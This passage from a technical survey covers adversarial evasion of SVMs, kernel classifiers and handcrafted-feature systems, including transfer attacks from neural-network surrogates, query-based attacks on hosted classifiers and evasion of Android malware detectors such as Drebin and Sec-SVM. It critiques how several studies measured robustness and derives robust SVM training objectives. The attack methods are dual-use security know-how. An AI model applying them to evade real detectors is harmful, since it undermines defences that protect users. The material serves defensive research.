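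The attack became far less effective when the attacker also had to train a substitute CNN on different people. In that setting, Carlini and Wagner's attack caused only 7% to 9% of genuine signatures to be rejected. A one-step gradient attack caused 60% to 64% to be rejected, but its perturbations were about three times as large. Neither attack got more than 2.3% of forgeries accepted. There is no equivalent experiment for CLBP because the extractor is a published rule with no secret weights, so an attacker who knows which features the system uses can compute them exactly.

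Hafemann and colleagues also retrained the CNN on worst-case perturbations, without changing how they trained the SVMs. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on every genuine signature, but the average RMSE rose from about 1.4 to between 3.2 and 3.5. For random forgeries, it rose from about 6 to about 11. The success rates hardly changed, so they alone would not have shown the improvement. The one-step attack got more skilled forgeries accepted than before (46% to 49%, up from 34% to 41%), which would have made the retrained features look worse.

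Cleaning the altered images had a larger effect on the success rates. Otsu's method chooses a brightness threshold that separates ink from paper, and the system sets everything on the paper side to 0. After this step, boundary walking's success rate on genuine signatures fell from 81% to 3.5% for the linear SVM and from 100% to 0% for the RBF SVM, both using CLBP features. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the CNN-based systems fell from 100% to between 18% and 22%. With the retrained CNN, 76% to 77% of Carlini and Wagner attacks still succeeded after cleaning, perhaps because the perturbations were larger.

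These attackers did not know about the cleaning. Hafemann and colleagues do not consider it a robust defence, because an informed attacker could limit the changes to ones that pass the threshold. Preprocessing already included the same step, but the attacks altered the images afterwards, so the high success rates in the table apply to someone who can insert an image after preprocessing. Someone who prints noise over a signature is also limited to darkening the paper. In early experiments, this restriction raised the RMSE by about 50%.

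### Kernel classifiers on raw pixels

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* found kernel classifiers more robust than neural networks overall. Both kinds of classifier received raw pixels, so the image experiments test kernels rather than handcrafted features. The three main datasets contain 28 × 28 grey-scale images of clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and digits (QMNIST).

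Besides kernel SVMs, the researchers trained two classifiers that have the same kind of score but minimise a different loss. Kernel ridge regression minimises squared error, and kernel logistic regression minimises logistic loss. They used the Gaussian (RBF) kernel and the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-z\|/\sigma)$, which has a sharp peak at each training point and fades more slowly at long range than the Gaussian kernel. For each type of classifier, they picked the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data.

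The neural networks were fully connected networks, LeNet (a small CNN), and WideResNet (a much larger CNN). The table shows accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks, where a budget of 8/255 means each pixel can change by up to 8 grey levels.

| Classifier | FashionMNIST: clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST: clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% |
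| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 30.4% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 48.2% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel classifiers have a large lead at both budgets, and their clean accuracy is at most 2.4 percentage points below LeNet's. On KMNIST, however, both CNNs beat all four kernel classifiers at 8/255, and LeNet also beats the Gaussian SVM at 20/255. In these figures, kernel classifiers are more robust than networks without adversarial training only for some datasets and budgets, whereas the paper concludes that they are consistently more robust.

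The most striking result is for KMNIST with perturbations of up to 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for a LeNet and 20.1% for a fully connected network. Both networks were adversarially trained, but only on perturbations of up to 16/255, so the test perturbations could be 2.5 times as large as any they had trained on. The Gaussian kernel alone can't explain the 73.4%, because other classifiers that used it did far worse. Ridge regression kept 12.5%, and the SVM kept 16.2% according to the paper's text or 3.9% according to its table.

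Gaussian logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy. On FashionMNIST it reached 87.0%, 3.6 points below LeNet and 6.6 below WideResNet. Its advantage under attack was often larger with only two classes. At 20/255 it beat a fully connected network by 70 points at separating T-shirts from bags.

The researchers also estimated the smallest $L_\infty$ perturbation for individual images by repeating the attack at different budgets and bisecting. On FashionMNIST they used 388 images that every model classified correctly, which avoids unequal clean accuracy. Logistic regression's median distance was larger than the adversarially trained networks', and on KMNIST it was nearly twice as large. But both distances are upper bounds, so their ratio can be too high or too low.

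Under $L_2$ attacks, Laplacian ridge regression performed about as well as fully connected networks and LeNets trained on $L_2$ perturbations of size 1. Ridge regression took about 30 seconds to train on FashionMNIST, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for those networks.

The advantage was smaller on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The researchers tested five pairs of classes, such as deer and trucks, and kernel classifiers beat the fully connected network on four of them, by up to 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel classifiers under $L_2$ attacks and more robust under $L_\infty$ attacks.

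On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a Gaussian kernel classifier reached only 62.6% clean accuracy. Letting it learn how to weight and combine the pixels raised this to 82.5%, but lowered its accuracy under attack at a perturbation size of 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. The version with learned weights was more accurate at very small perturbation sizes, up to at least 2/255.

### Whether the attacks on kernel classifiers were strong enough

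Each robust accuracy is the lower of the results from two gradient attacks. One is projected gradient descent (PGD) with 100 steps. The paper calls the other AutoAttack, but it is only one of the four attacks in that ensemble, which also includes Croce and Hein's boundary attack and Square Attack. The two attacks used in the study maximize the same loss, so they can fail for the same reason.

To look for gradient masking, the researchers also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the loss along random directions. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every kernel classifier that uses the exact kernel, and they took this as evidence that there was no masking. But SPSA was much too weak to be a good check. On KMNIST at 40/255, it left the Laplacian SVM with 69.2% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 11.4%. SPSA also used steps of at most 0.001 in pixel value, so it estimated nearly the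 same local slope that PGD follows, and a misleading slope would misdirect both attacks. The published SPSA tables also omit Gaussian logistic regression on KMNIST, the source of the 73.4%.

SPSA did uncover gradient masking in one case. Random-feature classifiers approximate a kernel with many randomly chosen waves, which makes them faster on large datasets. With the Laplacian kernel, some of these waves have very high frequencies, so the gradient at a single point can be misleading. On KMNIST at 8/255, one such classifier kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA.

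Masking may also affect Gaussian logistic regression. The researchers tried length scales $\sigma$ of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, which correspond to $\gamma$ values of 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.031, since $\gamma=1/(2\sigma^2)$. In Han and Rubinstein's experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, gradient descent usually failed at $\gamma$ values of 0.125 and 0.5, even though a better attack on ten-class MNIST succeeded every time at 0.5. Their gradient descent attack was weaker than PGD, so the same failure may not occur here, but the overlap in $\gamma$ makes it a real possibility.

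Other results fit the same explanation. Narrower Laplacian kernels generally looked more robust, as did less smooth kernels on three of the four datasets. PGD results can't show whether narrow kernels put the decision boundary in a better place or just flatten the score between training points.

If all ten scores are close to zero where a failed attack ends, the attack has probably drifted away from the training data into a flat region. A better test would use the logarithmic score on each pair of classes, with starting points from other classes and from a surrogate with a wider kernel.

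The researchers acknowledge that attacks tuned for networks might overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers. They consider this unlikely because kernel classifiers should have smooth loss surfaces, but a smooth surface can still be flat. They also note that they tested only simple datasets and norm-limited attacks on images, and that they have no theoretical guarantee that kernel classifiers are more robust. However, as *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* mentions, Wang's earlier thesis, *Adversarial examples in simpler settings* (2021), found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust.

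### Environmental sounds

In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) also found an advantage for SVMs. They classified sounds such as sirens and barking dogs from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. They compared two CNNs, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, with a linear SVM and an SVM on handcrafted features. These features came from SURF, which summarises brightness gradients in small patches, and a codebook of typical patches.

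The table shows averages over three datasets and two kinds of spectrogram. The fooling rate here is the share of all altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, attacks built on CNNs | Fooling rate, evasion attack built for SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 81% | 95% | 49% |
| AlexNet | 79% | 94% | 47% |
| Linear SVM | 65% | 67% | 93% |
| SVM on SURF codes | 75% | 51% | 60% |

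For the third column, Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked the CNNs using the CNNs' gradients, then tested the SVMs only on examples crafted on the CNNs. The column therefore compares white-box attacks on CNNs with transfer attacks on SVMs. An attack designed for SVMs fooled the linear SVM about as often as the gradient-based attacks fooled the CNNs.

The SVM on SURF codes was more robust, at 60%, but the attack may have been too weak. Its formulas use the SVM's gradient with respect to its own input and do not account for the SURF extractor. The results also omit the size of the perturbations, so readers cannot tell whether the attacks had the same budget for each classifier.

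The fooling rate includes mistakes that the classifiers made before the attack. The linear SVM had already misclassified about 35% of the sounds. If the attacks never corrected an existing mistake, the CNN-based examples fooled it on about 48% of the sounds it had classified correctly, not 67%. The corresponding figure for the SVM on SURF codes is 34%. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also report a combined figure for "SVM attacks", but it includes label flipping, which poisons the training data and is not an evasion attack.

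Preprocessing accounts for part of the SURF system's robustness. Removing a neural network that smooths the spectrograms made the system about 6 points less robust to the CNN attacks and 9 points less robust to the SVM attacks. The same smoothing might also have made a CNN more robust, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the SVM.

### The distance between the classes

The data also limit how robust a classifier can be. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* derives such a limit for linear classifiers from the class means. The argument is short when the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the means of the classes. The average $L_2$ distance to the boundary is then

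$$\frac12\cdot\frac{w\cdot m_++b}{\|w\|_2}-\frac12\cdot\frac{w\cdot m_-+b}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{w\cdot(m_+-m_-)}{2\|w\|_2}\le\frac12\|m_+-m_-\|_2.$$

The offset $b$ cancels, and the last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. An error-free linear classifier therefore has an average distance of at most half the distance between the means. The full theorem adds a term that grows with the error rate.

The paper illustrates this with images of vertical and horizontal lines. Suppose each 28 × 28 image contains one full-length line in a random position, and images with vertical lines are brighter by 0.02 at every pixel. Averaging over positions spreads the lines evenly across the image, so the class means differ only by 0.02 at each pixel. Half the distance between them is $0.01\times28=0.28$. A linear classifier that sums the pixels makes no errors and reaches this limit, but an attacker can fool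 it by slightly changing the brightness.

A nonlinear classifier could compare the brightest row with the brightest column instead. To fool it, the attacker has to fade 27 pixels of the line and brighten 27 pixels of a crossing line, each by 0.49. This is an $L_2$ distance of $0.49\sqrt{54}\approx3.6$, about thirteen times as far. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on clean images, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the more robust one.

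The limit also applies to a linear SVM on handcrafted features, but the class means and distances are then measured in feature space. Features that separate the class means better allow larger distances in that space. The extractor determines whether the attacker must also change more pixels. CLBP features, for instance, can change abruptly after a tiny change to the image.

### Why the studies disagree

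The studies often used weaker attacks on the SVMs or handcrafted features than on the neural networks. The signature study used Carlini and Wagner's attack on the CNN-based systems but random searches on the CLBP systems. The audio study used white-box attacks on the CNNs but transferred attacks on the SVMs. The kernel study used the same gradient attacks on all its classifiers, but those attacks may work better on networks. All three studies could therefore overstate the robustness of the SVMs or handcrafted features. The result on genuine signatures is more convincing because fooling the RBF SVM on CLBP took less distortion than fooling the CNN-based systems, even with a weaker attack.

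Weak attacks can also bias the comparison in favour of networks. In the 2013 PDF experiments, the neural network looked robust only because its score was too flat for the attack to make progress. An evaluator therefore can't correct for weak attacks by always adjusting the ranking in the same direction.

Success rates also depend on the kind of error the attacker wants. A signature system accepts only images that resemble one person's handwriting. A small change in almost any direction may be enough to get a genuine signature rejected, but getting a forgery accepted requires a specific change. Random searches easily find the first kind of change but rarely find the second. A single success rate that mixed genuine signatures with forgeries would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluator attacked.

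The choice of features can reverse a ranking even when the attack is the same. In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning* (2018), Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues trained a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network to tell 3s from 8s in MNIST. Their attack picks a random pixel, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the score moves towards the other class. With all 784 pixels as features, the attack needed a median of 903 steps for the linear SVM, 1,699 for the RBF SVM and 1,911 for the network. The linear SVM was clearly the easiest to fool, although the number of steps is not a distance.

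Izmailov and colleagues then removed pixels that hardly vary, which left 298 and made little difference. When they kept only the 17 most informative pixels, all three classifiers made fewer errors under attack, and the linear SVM lost less accuracy than the other two as the budget grew. A linear score adds up the effects of all the changed pixels, so an attacker with fewer pixels to change can shift the score less. However, the smaller feature set raised the error rate on clean digits.

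The 3s were also more vulnerable than the 8s. With 17 pixels and the largest budget, the error rate rose from 3.4% to 93% for 3s, but only from 6.0% to 55% for 8s. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the 3s varying less between images, so the same change moves them further outside their normal range.

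## Testing whether attacks transfer from neural networks

An evaluator who can't compute gradients through a decision forest or a feature extractor can craft the attack on a neural network instead, then check whether it also fools the classifier under test. A real attacker who doesn't know the classifier would probably do the same.

### Running the test

The evaluator trains a surrogate for the same task, alters inputs until the surrogate misclassifies them, and gives the altered inputs to the target. The surrogate's training data should be separate from the target's, unless the attacker is assumed to have the target's data. Neither model should have been trained on the inputs being attacked. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) trained its targets on 5,900 handwritten digits and its surrogates on 5,900 others, and attacked a further 1,000.

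An attacker who can query the target needs less data. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits, labelled them by querying the target, and trained a surrogate on them. They then shifted a copy of each digit a small step along the surrogate's gradient, added the copies to the training set, and queried the target again. After three rounds and 800 queries, attacks built on a logistic regression surrogate fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time. The attacks were allowed to make large changes, of up to about 77 grey levels per pixel.

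A fixed-budget attack suits a transfer test better than a minimum-norm attack, which stops just past the surrogate's boundary. For example, if the target is the linear SVM with $w=(3,4)$, its boundary is 2.4 away from the input $(3,2)$. A surrogate with weights $(4,3)$ can have its boundary at the same distance. The smallest perturbation that reaches this surrogate's boundary lowers the target's score from 12 to 0.48, which is still short of the target's boundary. A perturbation of length 2.5 in the same direction reaches both boundaries.

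Two control measurements help interpret the result. Random noise of the same size shows how much accuracy the target loses to any disturbance of that size, and a white-box attack on the target shows how much more effective a direct attack is than the transferred one. With more than two classes, the evaluator should also count any wrong label as a success. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), untargeted examples transfer easily between large image models, but targeted ones rarely produce the chosen label.

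If the altered inputs fool the target, it is vulnerable at that budget, however poor the surrogate was. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the target is robust, because the surrogate may have pointed the attack in the wrong direction. For example, a surrogate with weights $(4,-3)$ would move the input parallel to the target's boundary, so the attack would fail at every budget even though the boundary is only 2.4 away. Another survey, *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites evidence that adversarial examples don't always transfer, even when the models are not robust.

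### Transfer between families of classifiers

Papernot and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on five kinds of classifier trained on MNIST pixels: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They tested each set of examples on all five, and on an ensemble that takes the majority vote.

The decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the examples depending on which model they were crafted on. The neural network was the hardest, misclassifying 1% to 38%. Examples crafted on logistic regression fooled the linear SVM 91% of the time and the tree 87% of the time. The ensemble misclassified up to 44%, so voting among different kinds of classifier reduced misclassification but did not prevent it.

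Logistic regression was a better surrogate than the network for every target except the network itself. An evaluator who tests an SVM only with examples from a neural network may therefore miss a more effective transfer attack from a much simpler model.

These rates include digits that the target already got wrong before the attack. All the classifiers also learned from the same 50,000 training images, which makes transfer easier than it would be for an attacker without those images. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by 64 grey levels. The attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes than the others, which may explain some of the lowest rates.

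### What makes an attack transfer

For a small L2 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ that follows the surrogate's gradient, Demontis and colleagues show that the target's score falls by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_2\,\cos\theta,$$

where $g$ is the target's score and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attack has $\cos\theta=1$. In the example above, the surrogate with weights $(4,3)$ has a cosine of 0.96, so the attacker needs $2.4/0.96=2.5$. A surrogate with weights $(1,0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and needs a perturbation of 4.

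The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive its score is to changes in the input. Regularisation penalises complexity during training. Within each type of classifier, versions with stronger regularisation had shorter gradients and withstood white-box attacks better. Gradient lengths cannot be compared between types because they depend on the scale of the scores.

The surrogate's complexity also affects how well attacks transfer. A complex model's score can change considerably when the model is retrained on a new sample of the same data, so an attack may end at a local minimum that exists only in that surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested this on the digits 8 and 9 with SVMs, logistic and ridge regression, and neural networks. For every type, attacks transferred better from the more strongly regularised surrogate. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as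 well.

Random forests, attacked only by transfer, were easy to fool on these digits. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack flipped the result by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross some threshold in every tree.

On the Android malware data, where the attacker could only add up to 30 features, the forests were much more robust. The attack added the features that most influenced the surrogate's output, and many trees in the forest may not have used them. An exact attack on the forest could choose features that its trees use, so the failed transfer doesn't show that 30 additions are too few to evade the forest.

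The cyber-security survey gives another explanation for transfer, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Models trained on the same data may learn the same patterns, some of which predict the label well but are easy to disturb. Under this explanation, a handcrafted extractor would help only if it discarded those patterns.

### From VGG16 to edge histograms

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether HOG features stop attacks built on a neural network. As a surrogate, they fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels. They attacked it with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and ten-step PGD, at $L_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

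The targets were a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=3$, a decision tree, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM. The basic HOG setting used cells of 8 × 8 pixels, six edge directions and single-cell blocks for contrast normalisation. Six other settings varied the cell size, the number of directions or the block size. The eighth repeated the basic setting at the larger budget.

The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each classifier lost with the basic setting.

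| Classifier | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 44% | 32% | 74% | 52% |
| Decision tree | 41% | 34% | 58% | 43% |
| Linear SVM | 35% | 23% | 57% | 34% |
| RBF SVM | 58% | 42% | 82% | 65% |

The FGSM losses at 4/255 ranged from 17% to 59% across all seven HOG settings. AlexNet, an older convolutional network that takes the image directly, lost 14%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that HOG provides no inherent defence.

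Larger normalisation blocks helped most of the classifiers. With blocks of 3 × 3 cells, the loss under FGSM at 4/255 fell to 31% for the RBF SVM, 17% for nearest neighbours and 27% for the linear SVM. The decision tree's loss rose from 41% to 51%, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

### Memorised images

Hsain and colleagues appear to have attacked the same images they trained the classifiers on. They applied the attacks to the full training set and trained each classifier on all of the original images. They also give AlexNet's clean accuracy as 90%, which is its training accuracy, while its test accuracy was 84%.

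They had measured accuracy on unseen images by cross-validation when choosing each classifier's settings. The next table shows those figures beside the results of the FGSM attacks.

| Classifier | Unseen images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | Training images, 4/255 | Training images, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
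| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| RBF SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

The RBF SVM was more than twice as accurate on images it had memorised as on new ones. At a perturbation of 4/255, its accuracy on the memorised images fell to roughly its accuracy on new, unaltered images. The same is true of the tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier. Much of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the benefit of memorisation, which random noise might also have caused. The experiment had no random-noise control to check this.

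Memorisation can also hide the effect of an attack. An unaltered training image is its own nearest neighbour, which guarantees it one correct vote out of three. After a small change, the image may still be closest to its original and keep that vote, so the nearest-neighbour classifier could do worse on altered versions of images outside its training set.

The linear SVM had memorised almost none of its training images, so its 35% loss of accuracy at 4/255 is the best evidence that the attack still works after HOG feature extraction. At 8/255, all four classifiers did much worse than they had on unseen images, which is hard to explain only by the attack removing the benefit of memorisation. But the experiment doesn't show whether HOG weakens the attack, because it included no matching classifiers trained on raw pixels.

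### Why one step beat ten

FGSM caused a larger loss than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details that are specific to VGG16 and that HOG discards, while FGSM damages the edges that HOG measures. However, FGSM also did better than PGD against AlexNet, which doesn't use HOG.

A simpler explanation is that FGSM made larger changes. It moves almost every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can change many pixels by less. In the signature experiments, a one-step attack also transferred better between CNNs, but its perturbations were larger. Comparing FGSM and PGD at equal RMSE would test this explanation.

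The 32 results are also not fully independent, because they all come from one surrogate. The researchers did not repeat the experiments, but the shallow neural network they trained on HOG features gives an idea of the variation. Its clean accuracy was 48.5% in one run and 42.0% in another with the same HOG setting.

The reported size of the perturbations also needs checking. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the average cosine similarity between original and altered images was 0.83. A similarity that low requires a perturbation at least 56% as long as the image vector, but a change of 8 grey levels per pixel is that large only if the image is almost black. Either the similarity was not computed on ordinary pixel values, or the attacks exceeded their stated limit.

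### Transfer to traditional EEG classifiers

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, seem to have found the opposite. They attacked classifiers that detect the P300, a brain response to seeing a target image, in EEG recordings. Besides three CNNs, they tested a traditional system that filters the channels, computes covariance features and applies a linear classifier.

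Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The traditional system scored 89% on clean recordings averaged over ten image flashes, 78% with random noise, and 55% to 70% with perturbations crafted on the CNNs. White-box attacks reduced the CNNs' scores to between 3% and 16%. Zhang and Wu therefore describe the transfer as less effective, but they warn that traditional classifiers may need a different attack.

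Transfer between CNNs is a fairer comparison for the traditional system's result. On single recordings, attacks transferred between the shallowest CNN and the other two left balanced accuracy at 59% to 67%, which is similar. The inputs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the covariance features blocked the attack.

Later experiments attacked similar traditional systems directly. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) describes attacks on spellers, which let people type by looking at flashing characters. For four of eight patients with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, the attack cut the share of correctly typed characters from 79–100% to at most 10%. Perturbations made for one patient hardly ever worked on another's speller, so a transfer test between patients would have missed this weakness.

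A transferred attack can even work better on the new system than on the one it was made for. In another type of speller, which detects the flicker rate a person is watching, one person's perturbations produced the attacker's chosen character 17% of the time on the original system and 90% of the time on a more elaborate version.

Transfer also varies with the task. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) reports tests of perturbations that were each crafted on a CNN and added to every recording. The table shows the balanced accuracy of traditional classifiers at the largest perturbation size.

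| Task | Clean | Random noise | Perturbations from CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the P300 response | 73% | 73% | 56–68% |
| Detecting a response to errors | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| Recognising one of four imagined movements | 58% | 27% | 26–30% |

On the imagined-movement task, random noise lowered the classifier's score as much as the CNN perturbations did, so the drop is not by itself strong evidence of transfer. Some of the effect did come from transfer, because when both the noise and the perturbations were half as large, the classifier scored 42% with noise and 28% to 32% with the CNN perturbations.

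### Reconciling the two results

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Hsain and colleagues compare the accuracy loss with clean accuracy and with transfer to AlexNet, while Zhang and Wu compare it with white-box attacks on CNNs. The traditional EEG system lost 22% to 38% of its clean accuracy, within the range of 17% to 59% for HOG at 4/255. These percentages aren't equivalent because the tasks have different numbers of classes, but they don't show that one kind of handcrafted feature resists transfer and the other doesn't.

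The features may still differ in how well their gradients align with those of a CNN, which neither study measured. Both extractors have usable gradients, so an evaluator can measure the cosine similarity between each extractor's gradients and the CNN's. If this similarity predicts the losses on unseen inputs across several surrogates, after allowing for random noise, alignment would explain the remaining difference. A white-box attack through each extractor would then show how much weakness the transfer tests missed.

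## Training more robust SVMs and kernel classifiers

A defender can make a classifier harder to evade by training it to minimise the worst loss that an attacker with a given budget could cause on each training example, rather than the loss on the unmodified example. For a linear SVM, a short formula gives this worst-case loss, so training doesn't require generating attacks. No such formula exists for kernel SVMs, and the methods for them rely on bounds or approximations. The budgets below apply to the vector $x$ that the SVM receives.

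### The worst-case loss of a linear SVM

SVM training charges each example the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y(w\cdot x+b))$, which is zero once the example is on the correct side and outside the margin. An attacker who can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm can lower $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, by Hölder's inequality, and some perturbation achieves exactly that. The hinge loss never falls as the score gets worse, so the same perturbation causes the worst loss:

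$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\max\bigl(0,\,1-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\bigr)=\max\bigl(0,\,1-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_q\bigr).$$

This is the ordinary loss with a dual-norm penalty inside it. In the running example with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the input $(3,2)$ has a score of 12 and no loss. With an $L_2$ budget of 2.4 the penalty is also 12, so the worst-case score is 0 and the worst-case loss is 1. The objective remains convex, and standard solvers can minimise it.

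The penalty has no effect on examples that the attacker cannot push into the margin. Moving it outside the maximum gives a simpler upper bound, the hinge loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, which adds the full penalty to every example's loss.

The budget cannot be arbitrarily large. Suppose the two classes are equally common and have means $m_+$ and $m_-$. The average worst-case loss is then at least

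$$1-\tfrac12\,w\cdot(m_+-m_-)+\varepsilon\|w\|_q.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at least half the distance between the means, this is never below 1, the loss of an SVM whose weights and offset are all zero, so training cannot improve on that SVM. In the earlier example with vertical and horizontal lines, this happens at $L_2$ budgets of 0.28 and above. Computing this limit before training is useful because an SVM whose weights have collapsed to zero can look like a failure of the optimiser.

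### How much ordinary regularisation protects

Standard SVM training already penalises the length of $w$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this amounts to training against an attacker. For $n$ training examples,

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_p\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\bigr)$$

has the same solutions as

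$$\min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|_q+\sum_{i=1}^n\max\bigl(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr).$$

The theorem assumes that no hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data and that the attacker has a single budget $c$ to divide among all the examples. The usual SVM penalises the squared norm instead of the norm, but each penalty strength for one corresponds to some strength for the other.

In the proof, a unit of perturbation can raise the total loss by at most $\|w\|_q$. Since the classes overlap, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss rises at that full rate. The attacker can therefore maximize the loss by using the whole perturbation budget on an example that the SVM already misclassifies, which a real evasion attacker would leave alone.

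The implied budget is also small. Comparing the slopes of the two penalties gives $c=\|w\|_2/C$ for a trained SVM, where $C$ is the weight on margin violations. With $\|w\|_2=5$, $C=1$ and 1,000 training examples, the attacker can move the examples by a total distance of 5, or an average of 0.005 each. The input $(3,2)$ is 2.4 from the boundary, so protection against such small changes hardly matters.

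A separate budget for each example is the right model for evasion attacks, because an attacker can alter every malicious file. Xu and colleagues consider such budgets too conservative because they allow every example to move in the worst direction at once, which is a fair objection if the disturbance is noise.

By the same theorem, standardising the features, by dividing each by its standard deviation, makes the penalty on $w$ protect against changes to each feature in proportion to its standard deviation. This protection suits noise better than attacks, because an attacker may find a highly variable feature hard to change and a nearly constant one easy.

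### Spreading the weights

For an $L_1$ attacker, who changes only a few features, the penalty on the SVM's weights is the largest absolute weight, which encourages evenly spread weights. For an $L_\infty$ attacker, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which encourages a few large weights.

Suppose there are ten features. The first equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the other nine equal half the label. The table compares two linear classifiers, each with absolute weights that add up to 1.

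| | All weight on the first feature | Weight of 0.1 on each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score, in absolute value | 1 | 0.55 |
| $L_1$ distance to the boundary | 1 | 5.5 |
| $L_2$ distance | 1 | 1.74 |
| $L_\infty$ distance | 1 | 0.55 |

Spreading the weights makes the $L_1$ distance needed for evasion 5.5 times as large, but it nearly halves the $L_\infty$ distance because the weaker features lower the score. A defence that spreads the weights should therefore be tested in both norms, unless the domain rules one of them out.

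Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* to harden Drebin, the Android malware detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked. Drebin's features are binary, so the $L_1$ distance is the number of features changed. If an attacker changes $K$ features, the score falls by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, and so by at most $K\|w\|_\infty$. This bound gives a reason for spreading the weights, which earlier researchers had done with heuristics.

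Their classifier, Sec-SVM, minimises the usual SVM objective but keeps each weight between a lower and an upper limit:

$$w_k^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\text{ub}}.$$

Training uses stochastic gradient descent and clips the weights to their limits after every step. The limits can differ between features because some changes are harder to make than others. Adding a permission to an app is generally safe, for example, but removing one would break part of the app. An attacker who can only add features benefits only from those with negative weights, so only the lower limit matters for these additions. If no weight is below $-0.5$, an app with a score of 3 needs at least seven added features to get a negative score. The attacker may need fewer than seven edits to the code, because a single piece of inserted code can add several features.

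To choose $C$ and the limits, Demontis and colleagues add the accuracy on unaltered apps to a weighted measure of accuracy under attack. They average accuracy under attack over simulated white-box attacks that change from one feature up to some maximum. A defender can copy this procedure for any classifier, but the result will be tuned to the simulated attack.

Sec-SVM reportedly detects only slightly less malware than Drebin when nobody attacks. Its main drawback is that it needs many features, some of them redundant, so it takes longer to describe than a sparse classifier. Drebin explains each decision by listing the features that contributed most, and such a list is less informative when hundreds of weights have the same size.

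The benefit looks smaller against later attacks. DroidBreaker still evaded Sec-SVM every time, and it needed to change roughly six features, which is few for an app.

### A ball in input space and a ball in kernel space

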